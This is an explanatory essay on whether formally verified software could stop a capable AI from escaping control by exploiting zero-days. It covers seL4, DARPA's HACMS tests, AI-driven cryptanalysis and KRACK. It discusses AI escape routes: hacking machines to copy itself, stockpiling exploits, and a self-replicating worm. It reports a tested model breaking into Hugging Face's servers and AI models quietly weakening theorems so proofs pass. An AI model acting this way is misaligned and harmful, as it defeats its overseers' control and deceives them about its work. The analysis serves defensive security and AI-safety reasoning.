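# Is software security a bottleneck for a capable AI? Mathematical proof against zero-days

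## The claim, the objection and what has to be judged

Software security means keeping programs from doing what their owners forbid, even when someone is trying to make them do it. It matters in debates about AI because in many accounts of how an AI could escape human control, the AI hacks into other computers and uses them to copy itself or to gain money, information or control over machines. If software were secure enough to prevent this, the AI in those accounts would need another way to escape.

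Some people think software can be that secure. A program is a mathematical object, so it is possible to prove things about it. If someone has proved that a program contains no error an attacker could use, the attacker's intelligence doesn't matter, just as nobody, however clever, can find a largest prime number. Others reply that hardly any software in use has such a proof. Nearly all of it contains errors its makers do not know about, and an AI with enough computing power could find them, keep them secret and use them when it chose.

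The claim is mostly about software people could build, while the objection is mostly about software they have already installed, so the two conflict less often than one might expect. Defining the terms first helps show where they do conflict.

### One bug, followed to its end

Suppose a program for printing conference badges reserves 32 bytes of memory for a visitor's name, but its programmer forgot to check the name's length. This mistake is a *bug*, the general word for any error in a program, harmful or not. For years it may only spoil the badges of people with very long names. Then the organisers put the form on the web, where strangers can enter the name. If the name is too long, the extra characters overwrite adjacent memory, which in this program holds a value that decides which instruction the computer runs next. The bug has become a *vulnerability*, or flaw, which is a bug or design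 error that an attacker can use to make a system do what its owner forbids.

An *exploit* is a working method or program that uses the vulnerability, in this case by turning the spill into control of the computer. Eventually a programmer adds the missing length check and releases the corrected version. That change is a *patch*, and it protects only the machines on which someone installs it, so a badge printer that nobody has updated is still vulnerable.

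A flaw is a *zero-day* until someone who could fix it learns of it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Nicole Perlroth* episode, Perlroth, a journalist who has covered cyberwar, says the name refers to the zero days engineers have had to respond when the flaw comes to light. In Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the zero is the number of days between the discovery of the exploit and the first attack. Either way, the defender starts with no warning. A *stockpile* is a set of zero-days that an attacker keeps secret for later use. The main threat to it is *rediscovery*, when someone else independently finds one of the flaws and perhaps reports it.

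The badge program lacks *memory safety*, the property that a program never reads or writes memory it should not touch. Such failures turn up even in code tested for years. The Russian-language site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reported one in libexpat, a library that other programs use to read XML, a common text format for data. Certain inputs overflowed a reserved stretch of memory, just as the long name does in the badge program. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, found the flaw while trying to prove such libraries safe.

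Many flaws have nothing to do with memory. The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, imagines a medical database that should show patients' records only to doctors with US citizenship, but whose code also lets nurse practitioners see them. The program doesn't crash, and if nobody wrote the rule down, a person or an AI reading the code has no way to tell that the behaviour is wrong.

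The standard automated way to look for bugs is *fuzzing*, which means running a program on very many semi-random inputs to see which make it fail. Bowne and Spindler (2026) describe a case in which 105 million runs of lean-zip, a file-compression program, turned up two bugs. But when fuzzing finds no bugs, this is weaker evidence that none exist than it seems. Saxe, crediting the researcher Halvar Flake, compares hunting bugs to fishing in a murky lake: when the fish stop biting, the lake may be empty, or the angler may have brought the wrong rod.

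*Formal verification* is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. The badge printer's specification might require that, for every name of any length, the program writes no byte outside the 32 it reserved. There are about 10^96 possible names of 40 bytes, so no fuzzer will ever try them all, but a proof covers them all at once.

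Proof covers zero-days under certain conditions. Anything a proof takes for granted, such as correct hardware or trusted input, is an *assumption*. The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold in practice, which usually includes the processor and the program that checked the proof. For example, AI agents had proved lean-zip correct in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and fuzzing found two bugs, both in code outside the proof.

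### Who has argued what

The original claim that proof could stop an AI was more careful than the version that later circulated. In 2022 James Koppel, a computer scientist who works on programming tools, wrote in an online discussion of AI risk that unhackable systems are entirely possible. He argued that a vulnerability exists only because someone put it there, through a coding mistake or a broken assumption. He pointed to things people had already built, including seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and devices) with a machine-checked proof.

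Koppel also said that none of his examples was guaranteed against attacks on the hardware, such as Rowhammer, in which repeated access to one row of a memory chip flips bits in a neighbouring row. He asked how much the risk from AI would fall if engineers had brought the flaws in important programs close to zero and had upgraded most old software too, and deliberately set aside how hard that would be. A critic with some 25 years of hands-on security work thought the word "unhackable" was an overstatement, because somebody would have to specify correct behaviour for a huge system that keeps changing. The two also disagreed about layered defence.

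In the same year, Boaz Barak, then a computer scientist at Harvard, argued that verified systems might tilt the balance towards defenders, but that even without them he saw no reason for it to tip wholly to attackers. Attackers already race to find zero-days and exploit them before defenders can find and repair them, and he expected that race to continue when everyone had AI tools. He has kept to something like this view. When Anthropic held back its model Mythos in 2026 because of its skill at hacking, Barak, by then at OpenAI, urged Anthropic to release it, even in a version that refused too many security tasks. In a comment that appears in Transformer's *The Pentagon is already suffering the consequences of banning Anthropic*, he wrote that keeping models for internal use is itself risky.

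A much stronger claim has been attributed to George Hotz, but its full form comes from a commenter in a forum discussion. Hotz was the first hacker to unlock an iPhone and later interned at Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days. In August 2023 he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In the forum discussion of their debate, two participants expressed the two sides of the dispute. One wrote that existing zero-days were enough to take over almost any valuable target. The other credited Hotz with the idea of formally proven software and concluded that if every class of software error were eliminated, no technical attack would succeed, however intelligent the attacker.

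Hotz takes the other side of the question in his own account of the debate, *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023). He lists as a point of disagreement whether AIs would use formal languages such as Lean or Coq (an older language for machine-checked proofs) at all. He says people mostly avoid these languages because searching for a working program is harder in them, and he does not attribute that difficulty to any human limitation. He expects AI to become a better programmer than he is and still write bugs. In his view, a programmer who writes none is working too slowly and will lose in a competitive environment.

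He does think that some barriers would hold. He expects that a superintelligence will not crack the keys of AES, the standard cipher for protecting data. Guessing a key would indeed take too long. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a machine that tried 10^18 of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. But this calculation covers only guessing. Nobody has proved that AES has no shortcut, and the program that stores the key could still have a bug, however strong the cipher is.

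By April 2026 Hotz was arguing that zero-days are common and cheap. Telecomlive's *Why Anthropic and everyone else ‘scared’ of the company’s latest AI model* quotes him as writing that they are "not that hard to find in most software", and reports his offer to produce one a day until the next major model came out. His target was the alarm over Mythos, which had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. (So the man whose name is attached to invulnerable software is also a witness for the abundance of flaws.)

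Thane Ruthenis, who writes on AI risk, makes the most sweeping version of the objection. He argues that it is close to impossible for anything short of a superintelligence to build a complex system that would withstand a superintelligent attack, because attacks can cut across the layers engineers use to think about a system. One example he mentions is getting data out of a computer with no network connection by varying the speed of its hard drive while a nearby microphone picks up the sound. Someone checking the software would take the drive's behaviour for noise, and someone checking the room would see an ordinary microphone.

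In a forum reply to Ruthenis, one commenter argues that popular accounts make computer security look worse than it is, because nobody writes about failed break-ins or pays researchers for exploits that do not work. These accounts also leave out the organisations that attackers ignored or could not get into. Citing another commenter's expertise, he adds that hardware attacks such as Rowhammer require detailed knowledge of the particular machine, so success against one does not carry over to the next. The reporting bias is a good reason to distrust impressions drawn from headlines, but it cannot be used to estimate how many flaws there are. He concedes that an uncontrolled superintelligence would win eventually, but argues that delaying it is still valuable.

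### What "mathematically invulnerable" can mean

The phrase covers at least four claims, and evidence for one of them often gets spent on another.

The weakest claim is that some systems can be proved secure, in a stated respect and under stated assumptions. This is Koppel's claim, and seL4 is one such system. Even his critic supported formal methods, but objected to the salesmanship.

The next claim is that people could prove most software secure, or at least the software that matters. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, comes close to this when he proposes hardening infrastructure with formally verified techniques so that even a malicious AI could not use it to cause harm. In 2022 the obvious objection was cost, which has since dropped. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of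 the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, the kind of work that used to take experts years. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, is "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified software, but he regards a proof that a stretch of synthetic DNA is safe for humans as wildly beyond present science. Saxe thinks the enthusiasm has become a meme, and that organisations will always have rules nobody has written into a specification. With evidence on both sides, it remains an open question how much software people could prove secure, and much of the answer depends on who can say what the software is supposed to do.

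A third claim, which nobody in this dispute defends, would be that most software in use is already invulnerable. Anthropic opens its account of its verification work by calling most software "riddled with bugs" that AI can now easily find and exploit, even though it has every reason to promote what proof can do. The claim should still be listed separately because a listener can assume it without noticing, by reasoning that seL4 has a proof, so software can be secure, so the bank's software is secure.

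The strongest claim is that nobody can breach a proved system by any means. The forum participant who credited Hotz with the idea came closest to making this claim, but he meant only that no message a computer could receive would breach it, and he agreed that an AI would then turn to physical attack. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about proof but does not become confident in a system just on hearing that it is formally verified, since people mean many different things by the phrase and verified systems can still have bugs. Lean-zip, for example, had two bugs that did not invalidate its proof but would still have interested an attacker.

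### What the zero-day argument needs

The reply also has parts, but each depends on the one before it, so a critic can accept the earlier parts without accepting the later ones.

The most basic claim is that nearly all software has unknown flaws. Almost everyone accepts this, including Koppel, who held only that flaws can be avoided.

The next claim up is that AI can find them, and much testimony on this appeared in 2026. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, endorses the advice to prepare for a world in which zero-day exploits are "dime-a-dozen" and many attackers have abilities far beyond their own skill. Transformer reports that Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, said he had found more bugs in a few weeks with Mythos than in the rest of his life. It also reports that the AI scientist Yann LeCun dismissed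 the affair as self-delusion. Carlini works for the company that makes Mythos, which is a reason to want measurements as well. Hotz complained that such flaws were never hard to find, and if he is right, the claim that AI can find them is even more plausible.

The AI must also be able to hoard the flaws it finds. This is a separate and less certain claim, because people who report and repair flaws have access to the same tools. Whether a stockpile survives depends heavily on how common flaws are in the software. If a system has a hundred exploitable parts and its defenders repair twenty, an attacker can still use the other eighty. If it has only three, a few weeks of repairs may eliminate the whole stockpile. Only some plans require hoarding. An AI that uses each flaw within an hour of finding it needs no stockpile, but one that plans to attack thousands of systems at once needs a large stockpile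 that stays usable.

The last step in the argument, which is easy to overlook, is that the flaws are enough for the AI to achieve its objective. A zero-day in a web browser gets an attacker into the browser. Getting from there to a company's payroll or a factory's controls takes further steps, each with its own obstacles, and controlling computers does not by itself give an AI power over people. Zero-days may also be unnecessary. Saxe describes a computer worm (a program that spreads by itself) that persuades people to hand over their passwords and card details, uses them to buy computing power, makes more copies of itself and repeats the process, all without exploiting any software bugs.

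The milder claims on each side are compatible. Some software can be proved secure, most of it could perhaps be proved secure in time, and nearly all of it has flaws today. The conflict arises when someone concludes that a whole organisation is safe because one component has been proved secure, or that an attack on a particular target will succeed because flaws exist somewhere.

### What a judge has to fix first

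A *route* is a complete sequence of steps from an attacker's starting point to its objective. A *bottleneck* is a requirement that would stop or greatly slow an otherwise capable AI. Software security is a bottleneck if every route to the objective contains at least one step that secure software blocks or greatly slows. The attacker needs only one route without such a step. One well-proved program can close only the routes that run through it, so nobody can settle the question for software in general.

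The first thing to judge is what the AI needs to break into. If it wants computing power from any source, it can attack the weakest machines, and hardening most of the world's computers may only redirect it to the rest. A strong defence is much more useful when the AI must get into one particular control system, because it can't switch to an easier target.

The attacker also has to be described, and "a capable AI" is an incomplete description unless it includes how much computing power the AI has. Willison (2026), a programmer, relays Drew Breunig's observation that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos did better the more the testers spent on running it. That gives defenders a strong incentive to spend as much as they can on reviewing their own code. The reply to Ruthenis predicts that an AI that has escaped its laboratory will be far less capable than it was inside, because it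 will have left the best hardware behind.

How long the AI has affects the answer more than people tend to assume. A defence that holds for a month is useless against an AI that can wait for years, but it may decide the outcome if the owners notice the intrusion within a day and shut the system down. The answer also depends on whether time is counted from when the AI begins looking for flaws or from when it arrives with a stockpile of them.

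Another question to judge is whether defenders have AI similar to the attackers' at the same time. Barak's position depends on it. Schneier describes AI as superhumanly good at both patching and exploiting flaws, so the same advance can help either side, though not necessarily at the same time. OpenAI said, in a statement quoted by GRC, that in July 2026 an OpenAI model under test used stolen credentials and zero-days to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected and stopped it.

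Once those four things are settled, the first step in checking a real system is to read what its security proof states, if it has one, and look for what the proof leaves out. The second is to estimate how much of the remaining software anyone could verify. The next three are to test how well AI finds flaws in software that its makers have already tried to secure, work out how long a stockpile of such flaws would stay useful, and compare how quickly flaws are found with how quickly they are repaired. The last is to count the ways into the organisation that need no software flaw, since a stolen password works just as well on a perfectly verified program.

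## Reading a security proof

A security proof ends in a theorem, usually of the form "if the machine works as described and certain conditions hold, the program always behaves as specified." A reader examines four things in order: the specification, which defines the behavior that was proved; the model of the machine, which describes mathematically how its memory, numbers and instructions behave; the assumptions; and the checker, which is the program that verified each line of the proof. The proof itself may run to hundreds of thousands of lines, but the reader can skip it because the checker has already verified it.

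### A proof that fits in a paragraph

The badge printer needs a routine that copies the n bytes of a visitor's name into a buffer, a reserved stretch of memory with room for b bytes. The buffer's slots have the numbers 0 to b − 1. With the length check in place, the routine goes like this:

1. If n > b, report an error and stop.
2. Set a counter i to 0.
3. As long as i < n, copy byte i of the name into slot i of the buffer and add 1 to i.

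The proof must establish that the routine never writes outside the buffer, meaning that whenever it writes to slot i, 0 ≤ i < b.

The routine writes only in step 3, and it reaches step 3 only if n ≤ b, because otherwise it would have stopped in step 1. It writes only while i < n, so i < n ≤ b, and therefore i < b. The counter i starts at 0 and only goes up, so i ≥ 0. Every write therefore lands inside the buffer.

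The proof holds for every name, name length and buffer size, while a tester can only try a sample. Suppose the programmer had mistakenly written "n > b + 1" in step 1. The routine would then go wrong only when n is exactly b + 1, and someone testing random 64-bit lengths would hit that case about once in 18 quintillion tries. A good fuzzer tries lengths near the limit on purpose and would probably catch this mistake, but only because somebody guessed where such errors tend to be. Anyone attempting the proof would find the mistake at once, because the check would guarantee only n ≤ b + 1, and i < b would no longer follow.

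The specification here is weaker than it looks, because a routine that does nothing also never writes outside the buffer. To exclude such a routine, the specification must also require that slot j ends up holding byte j of the name, for every j below n, and that the rest of memory stays unchanged. A proof that a program does exactly what a full description requires is a proof of *functional correctness*. A worse gap is that the specification doesn't limit what the routine reads. If the caller gives n as 30 but the name is only 5 bytes long, the routine will copy 25 bytes of adjacent memory, perhaps someone's password, onto the badge. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library disclosed in 2014, worked in much this way. To rule it out, the specification needs a second condition, that n is no greater than the actual length of the name.

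The model of the machine matters as soon as the routine does arithmetic. Suppose the programmer wants to store one extra byte to mark the end of the name, and so checks that n + 1 ≤ b. This check is correct for ordinary whole numbers. But a 32-bit counter wraps round to 0 after 4,294,967,295, so if n has that value, n + 1 is 0, the check passes, and the routine starts copying four billion bytes into a 32-byte buffer. Someone could prove this routine safe if they modelled the machine's numbers as ordinary whole numbers, but not if they modelled the wrap-around.

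The proof also assumes that the buffer has b bytes, that no other program changes n between the check and the copying, and that the memory chip keeps what the routine stores in it. A programmer could also delete step 1 and add n ≤ b to the assumptions. The proof would stay almost the same and a checker would accept it, but every program that calls the routine would then have to make sure that n ≤ b. So a routine with a length check and one without can both have a valid proof of memory safety, and the difference may be one line in the list of assumptions.

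The proof checker needs the least worry. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes it as a small, trusted program that verifies that every step follows from the rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs an especially good thing to have an AI write, because if the AI produces nonsense, the checker rejects it and the AI tries again. But the checker only verifies that the proof establishes the theorem as written. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that AI models sometimes quietly weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. The checker would accept a valid proof that a routine is safe when n = 0, even if the theorem was meant to cover every n, so a reader has to start with the specification.

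### Why no program can check every program

Although the proof above is mechanical, no program can correctly label every piece of software "safe" or "unsafe".

Suppose someone had built a checker that could always tell whether a program is safe. For any program Q, we could write a new program that first runs Q inside a simulator, where Q can do no damage, and then, if Q finishes, writes one byte past the end of a buffer. The new program is unsafe exactly if Q finishes, so the checker could tell whether any program finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that runs it on the second program's own code and then does the opposite of the result, stopping if the result is "runs forever" and looping forever if the result is "finishes", so the result would be wrong either way.

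Henry Rice generalised the result in 1953. Take any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. *Rice's theorem* states that no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. (Strictly speaking, writing past a buffer is a matter of how a program runs, not of what it computes, but the argument just given covers it. And a real computer has finite memory, so in principle a checker could go through all its states. One kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 of them.)

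The theorem rules out only a single method that gives the right answer for every program, so it isn't an argument against formal verification in general, though people sometimes take it as one. A tool can still answer "safe" for some programs and "don't know" for the rest, and engineers can still prove particular programs safe, as with the copying routine. If they can't prove a program safe, they can rewrite it until they can.

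The same limit applies to attackers. No AI, however capable, has a method guaranteed to decide for every program whether it contains a flaw. Neither side should conclude much from this, since an attacker needs only one flaw and a defender wants proofs only for certain programs.

### What seL4's proofs establish

The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of verified code, compared with the copying routine's three steps. A proof about the kernel is also much more useful, because an attacker who takes over the kernel of an ordinary computer controls the whole computer.

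seL4 is a *microkernel*, which means that its designers left nearly everything out. File systems, network software and most of the code that drives particular devices run on top of it as ordinary programs. A program can use a piece of memory or send a message to another program only if it holds a *capability* for doing so, a sort of ticket that the kernel issues and that programs cannot forge. As Kleppmann recounts, the kernel consisted of 8,700 lines of code in the programming language C in 2009, and the proof took 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof for each line of program. Linux, by comparison, has tens of millions of lines.

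The proof links an abstract specification to the C code, and the C code to the binary, the machine instructions that the processor runs. The specification describes what the kernel does in response to every request, but not how. The first link, functional correctness, guarantees that the specification allows anything the C code can do. For instance, a specification might allow the kernel to choose any program that is ready to run. If the C code chooses by walking down a list, the proof has to show that it always picks a program that is ready. In seL4's own summary, the code behaves as specified "and nothing more". Those last three words are important for security because a hidden way in would be behaviour that the specification doesn't contain.

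The next link runs from the C code to the binary. A compiler translates the C code into machine instructions, and compilers have bugs. Without this link, the compiler would be part of the trusted base, and a translation error could make the binary violate the specification even if the C code satisfied it. The link ensures that whatever is true of the specification is also true of the instructions on the chip.

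That allows the project to prove its security theorems about the specification, which is far simpler than the code, and then apply them to the code. *Integrity* means that a program cannot change data without authorisation. *Confidentiality* means that a program cannot learn anything from another program without authorisation. This is harder to define precisely, because information can leak without anyone copying it. The usual definition considers two runs of the system that differ only in a secret held by program A. If program B has no right to learn from A, everything B can observe must be the same in both runs. seL4's proofs also cover *availability*, which means that one program cannot interfere with another's access to resources.

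As a side effect, the proof rules out buffer overflows like the badge printer's in the verified code. It also rules out several other classes of common programming error, such as using a memory address that points to nothing. Nobody had to look for these errors one at a time, because a kernel that contained them would do things its specification doesn't allow.

The security theorems depend on how the system is set up. If a designer gives the camera software permission to write into the flight controls' memory, seL4 will allow it to do so, and the theorems will still be true. Integrity holds only between components that have no write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between *domains*, which are groups of programs to which the kernel allots processor time separately. The project has a language for describing which components may access what, and a program that sets up the system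 to match the description when the computer starts. For some versions of the kernel, there is a proof that the program does this correctly.

"Some versions" is a qualification worth taking seriously. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists what the project has proved for each kind of chip, and the lists are quite different:

| Chip and board | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary matches C code |
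|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V (HiFive) | yes, except a shortcut for common requests | yes | yes | not listed |
| 64-bit Arm (Jetson TX2) | yes | in progress | not listed | not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | yes, except a shortcut for common requests | not listed | not listed | not listed |

(seL4's separate page explaining its proofs does include the 64-bit RISC-V version among those with a proved binary.) The list contains no security theorem for the x86 chips in the last row, which are the kind in most servers and many desktop computers. Someone who hears that a product "runs on the formally verified seL4 kernel" would therefore need to know which chip it uses and check that row. For all the verified versions, the proofs leave out the kernel's startup code and the hardware that limits which memory a device such as a network card can reach.

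The checker is Isabelle/HOL, whose designers tried to keep the part that people have to trust as small as possible. The project still tests the verified code, partly to find out whether the specification describes what the developers intended, which no proof can establish.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since the team finished the proof in 2009, in more than 15 years of testing and use. A project's claims about its own product deserve some suspicion, but the project also acknowledges on the same page that people found defects over those years in versions of the kernel without a proof, such as the one that runs on several processor cores at once. Even in the verified versions, they found small defects in every kind of code that the proof left out, including the startup code. The proof is probably the reason for the difference,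 since the unverified parts were presumably written just as carefully and someone was evidently looking for bugs.

CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of functional correctness, provides similar evidence from outside the project. In a study that seL4 quotes, researchers used about six years of processor time to test it with Csmith, a tool for finding bugs in compilers. By early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith found no cases of wrong output code.

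### A helicopter under attack

A kernel that keeps programs apart is only useful if engineers can build something on it. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested whether they could in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). Its two main aircraft were a hobbyist's quadcopter that all the researchers could work on and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

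A "red team" of penetration testers, who break into systems professionally to find their weaknesses, attacked both aircraft before and after the researchers rebuilt the software. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers were confident at the start that nobody could hack the helicopter. The red team quickly broke into its computer system and from there into the flight-control computer, which gave the team control of everything.

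The quadcopter had the same weakness. Its software was not divided into separate parts, so breaking into any of it gave access to all of it. The researchers rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines using formal methods, the family of mathematical techniques that includes formal verification, and divided the software on its main computer into partitions. They then did much the same for the helicopter, using seL4 to keep the partitions apart. Most of the rewritten code did not get a proof as complete as seL4's. The quadcopter's flight software, for example, was written in Ivory, a programming language whose design rules out memory errors. The researchers took particular care over *parsers*, the routines that turn outside input into a form the program can use. DARPA blames buggy parsers for a significant fraction of successful attacks, and the libexpat flaw was also in a parser.

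The red team had six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter and failed, even though the researchers had given it their design documents, source code and binaries. DARPA then made the test much harder for the defence by giving the attackers access to the partition that ran the helicopter's camera. They could do what they liked inside that partition, but they failed to reach the other systems or disrupt anything outside it.

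The researchers repeated this test in the air, with two test pilots on board. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019), which relays an article in Communications of the ACM, describes attacks on the main mission computer by rogue camera software and by a virus on a USB stick plugged in during maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft. DARPA says only that the red team failed. The two accounts are consistent if DARPA means that the red team could not get from the compromised parts to the others. The partitions were there to prevent that movement.

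DARPA describes the attackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera's partition. In *DARPA’s HACMS Program*, Kathleen Fisher, who founded the programme, concludes more modestly that systems built this way could be "significantly more secure than current norms". Her description fits the aircraft as a whole better, because the strength of the proofs varied from part to part. The guarantee applies to the separation between partitions, provided the kernel's assumptions hold.

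Six weeks of work by a human team some years ago is weak evidence of what an AI could do with a thousand times the effort. But a proof doesn't get weaker as the attacker gets smarter, so the test was mainly useful for checking what nobody had proved: whether the engineers had set up the permissions correctly, whether the chip behaved as the model assumed, and whether the specification left out a way in. A more capable attacker might well get different answers to those questions.

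### The arithmetic of keys

In cryptography, one more bit in a key doubles the work of an attacker who tries every possible value. Schneier, in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, points out that the same bit adds only slightly to the defender's work, and that cryptographers have exploited this imbalance for many years. If an AI designed computers a million times faster than today's, 20 more bits of key would cancel the gain. Programmers have no similarly easy way to double the work of finding a bug.

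As with AES, though, there may be a shortcut faster than guessing. One example is the best published general attack on *elliptic-curve cryptography*, which protects much of the web. The attack takes a number of steps close to the square root of the number of possible keys, so breaking a 256-bit key takes only about 2^128 steps. Cryptographers choose their keys with this attack in mind, but they cannot rule out a better one that nobody has published.

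Ruling it out would mean proving that no algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet, solves the underlying problem quickly. Mathematicians have no such proofs for the problems that cryptographers use. Cryptographers instead rely on a *hardness assumption*, a conjecture that the problem is hard, which people believe because many clever people have tried to solve it and failed. One well-known cipher, the one-time pad, needs no such conjecture. It combines a message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that it is unbreakable, since the scrambled text could equally well stand for any message of that length. But the two sides must first share as much secret key as they will ever send in messages, so it is rarely practical.

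Some conjectures look safer than others. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green contrasts symmetric ciphers with *public-key cryptography*. In a symmetric cipher such as AES, both sides share a secret key, and the designers can make the scrambling as messy as they like, which leaves an attacker little structure to work with. Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate securely without sharing a secret first. It needs a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse, except for someone who holds a particular secret. People have found only a handful of suitable problems, all neatly structured, and Green thinks too few people have studied them for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. He considers these problems a promising area for AI.

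### What AI did to cryptography in 2026

Green was writing in July, the day after Anthropic published two attacks by its model Claude Mythos Preview, neither of which affected anything in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 worth of computing to reduce the expected number of steps to break HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The other attack was on a weakened form of AES with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. It was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack, a gain that ten more bits of difficulty would cancel, and it still required the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing.

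By December that was no longer true. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's secret communications, told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer public-key schemes that should withstand quantum computers. The advisory mentioned recent discoveries by AI companies that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted, with early reactions, in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the scheme or publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the post-quantum standards were unaffected.

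The scheme appears to be elliptic-curve cryptography. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer whom Tsai quotes, inferred from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the weakness is in a weaker version of elliptic-curve cryptography and could be exploited without a quantum computer. Google's plan for Chrome also suggests this. According to *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), on 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, if they sign with keys on a common 256-bit curve called P-256.

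AI has weakened cryptography that people rely on every day, and nobody outside a small circle knows by how much. An attack that still takes 2^100 steps would be embarrassing but impractical, while at 2^60 steps a well-funded attacker could forge the signatures a browser uses to check that it has reached the right bank. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

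Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that ML-KEM, one of the post-quantum standards, now protects about 70% of browser traffic to Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. ML-KEM usually works alongside an older scheme, and an eavesdropper has to break both. The move to post-quantum signatures is further behind. Messages that an adversary recorded before the change remain exposed, because no later improvement can re-encrypt the adversary's copies.

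The newer schemes also rest on conjectures. Martin's article is about a separate set of four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November. One describes a quantum attack on ML-KEM and a related signature standard. The attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations, so it is no threat to anyone, and the other three papers support the security of such schemes. This is encouraging, but for decades people had the same kind of reason to trust elliptic curves. As recently as June, Schneier wrote that AI was not advancing cryptography.

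Suppose a company has a formally verified program for signing with P-256. The theorem is that the program computes exactly the signatures that the standard prescribes and never touches memory it shouldn't. Someone who could carry out a mathematical attack on the curve could forge the company's signature, even though the theorem would still be true. This is because the programmers assumed, rather than proved, that the mathematical problem behind the signatures is hard to solve. An AI could overturn that assumption, even though it could not overturn the proof.

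Where a property has been proved, the guarantee is as strong as believers in unhackable software hope. On a Sabre Lite board whose hardware works as the model describes, and with permissions set correctly, no program can use any sequence of requests to seL4 to write to memory it has no right to change, however intelligent its author. This rules out a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has invented yet, but only for one component. The kernel in the helicopter kept the attackers inside the camera's partition but did not protect the camera itself.

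## Looking for what a security proof leaves out

Most failures of proved systems resemble the forged P-256 signature: nobody refutes the theorem, but something outside it turns out to differ from what its authors supposed. Someone judging a real product can go through the places where this tends to happen:

1. The specification. Does it forbid what the owner is afraid of?
2. The unproved code. Which parts of the product have no proof, and what do they pass to the parts that have one?
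3. The hardware. Can the chips do anything that the model leaves out?
4. The tools. Which programs translate, check and run the proved code, and has anyone tested them?
5. The conditions. Who makes sure that they hold once the program is in use?

### A Wi-Fi handshake with a proof

The WPA2 security protocol protects most Wi-Fi networks. When a laptop joins a network, it and the router agree on a fresh encryption key by exchanging four messages, called the *handshake*. Vanhoef notes in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that the handshake's design had a security proof and that nobody had found a weakness in it in 14 years. In 2017 he and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack on the handshake that let someone within radio range read much of what a laptop sent.

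The attack exploits the way Wi-Fi handles lost radio messages. If the router receives no reply to its third message, it sends the message again, and the laptop reinstalls the same key, which resets a counter to 0. The laptop encrypts a message by adding to it a stream of random-looking digits computed from the key and the counter, so using the same key and counter values again produces the same stream.

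Suppose the stream begins 4 1 7 and the laptop's message is 2 5 0. The laptop adds them digit by digit, dropping any tens, and sends 6 6 7. After the reset, it encrypts 9 0 3 with the same stream and sends 3 1 0. Much network traffic is predictable, so an attacker can often guess the first message. Subtracting that message digit by digit from 6 6 7 gives the stream, and subtracting the stream from 3 1 0 in the same way gives the second message. This is why the key of a one-time pad can be used safely only once. The attacker can block the laptop's reply to cause the reset, instead of waiting for a message to get lost.

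The proof showed that the key stays secret and that the laptop and the router have correctly identified each other. KRACK violates neither property, since the attacker never learns the key or the Wi-Fi password. But the model behind the proof did not include the laptop installing the key, so it could not include a requirement to install it only once. The encryption method also had a security proof, which assumed that the counter never repeats under the same key, but nobody had proved that the handshake would satisfy that condition.

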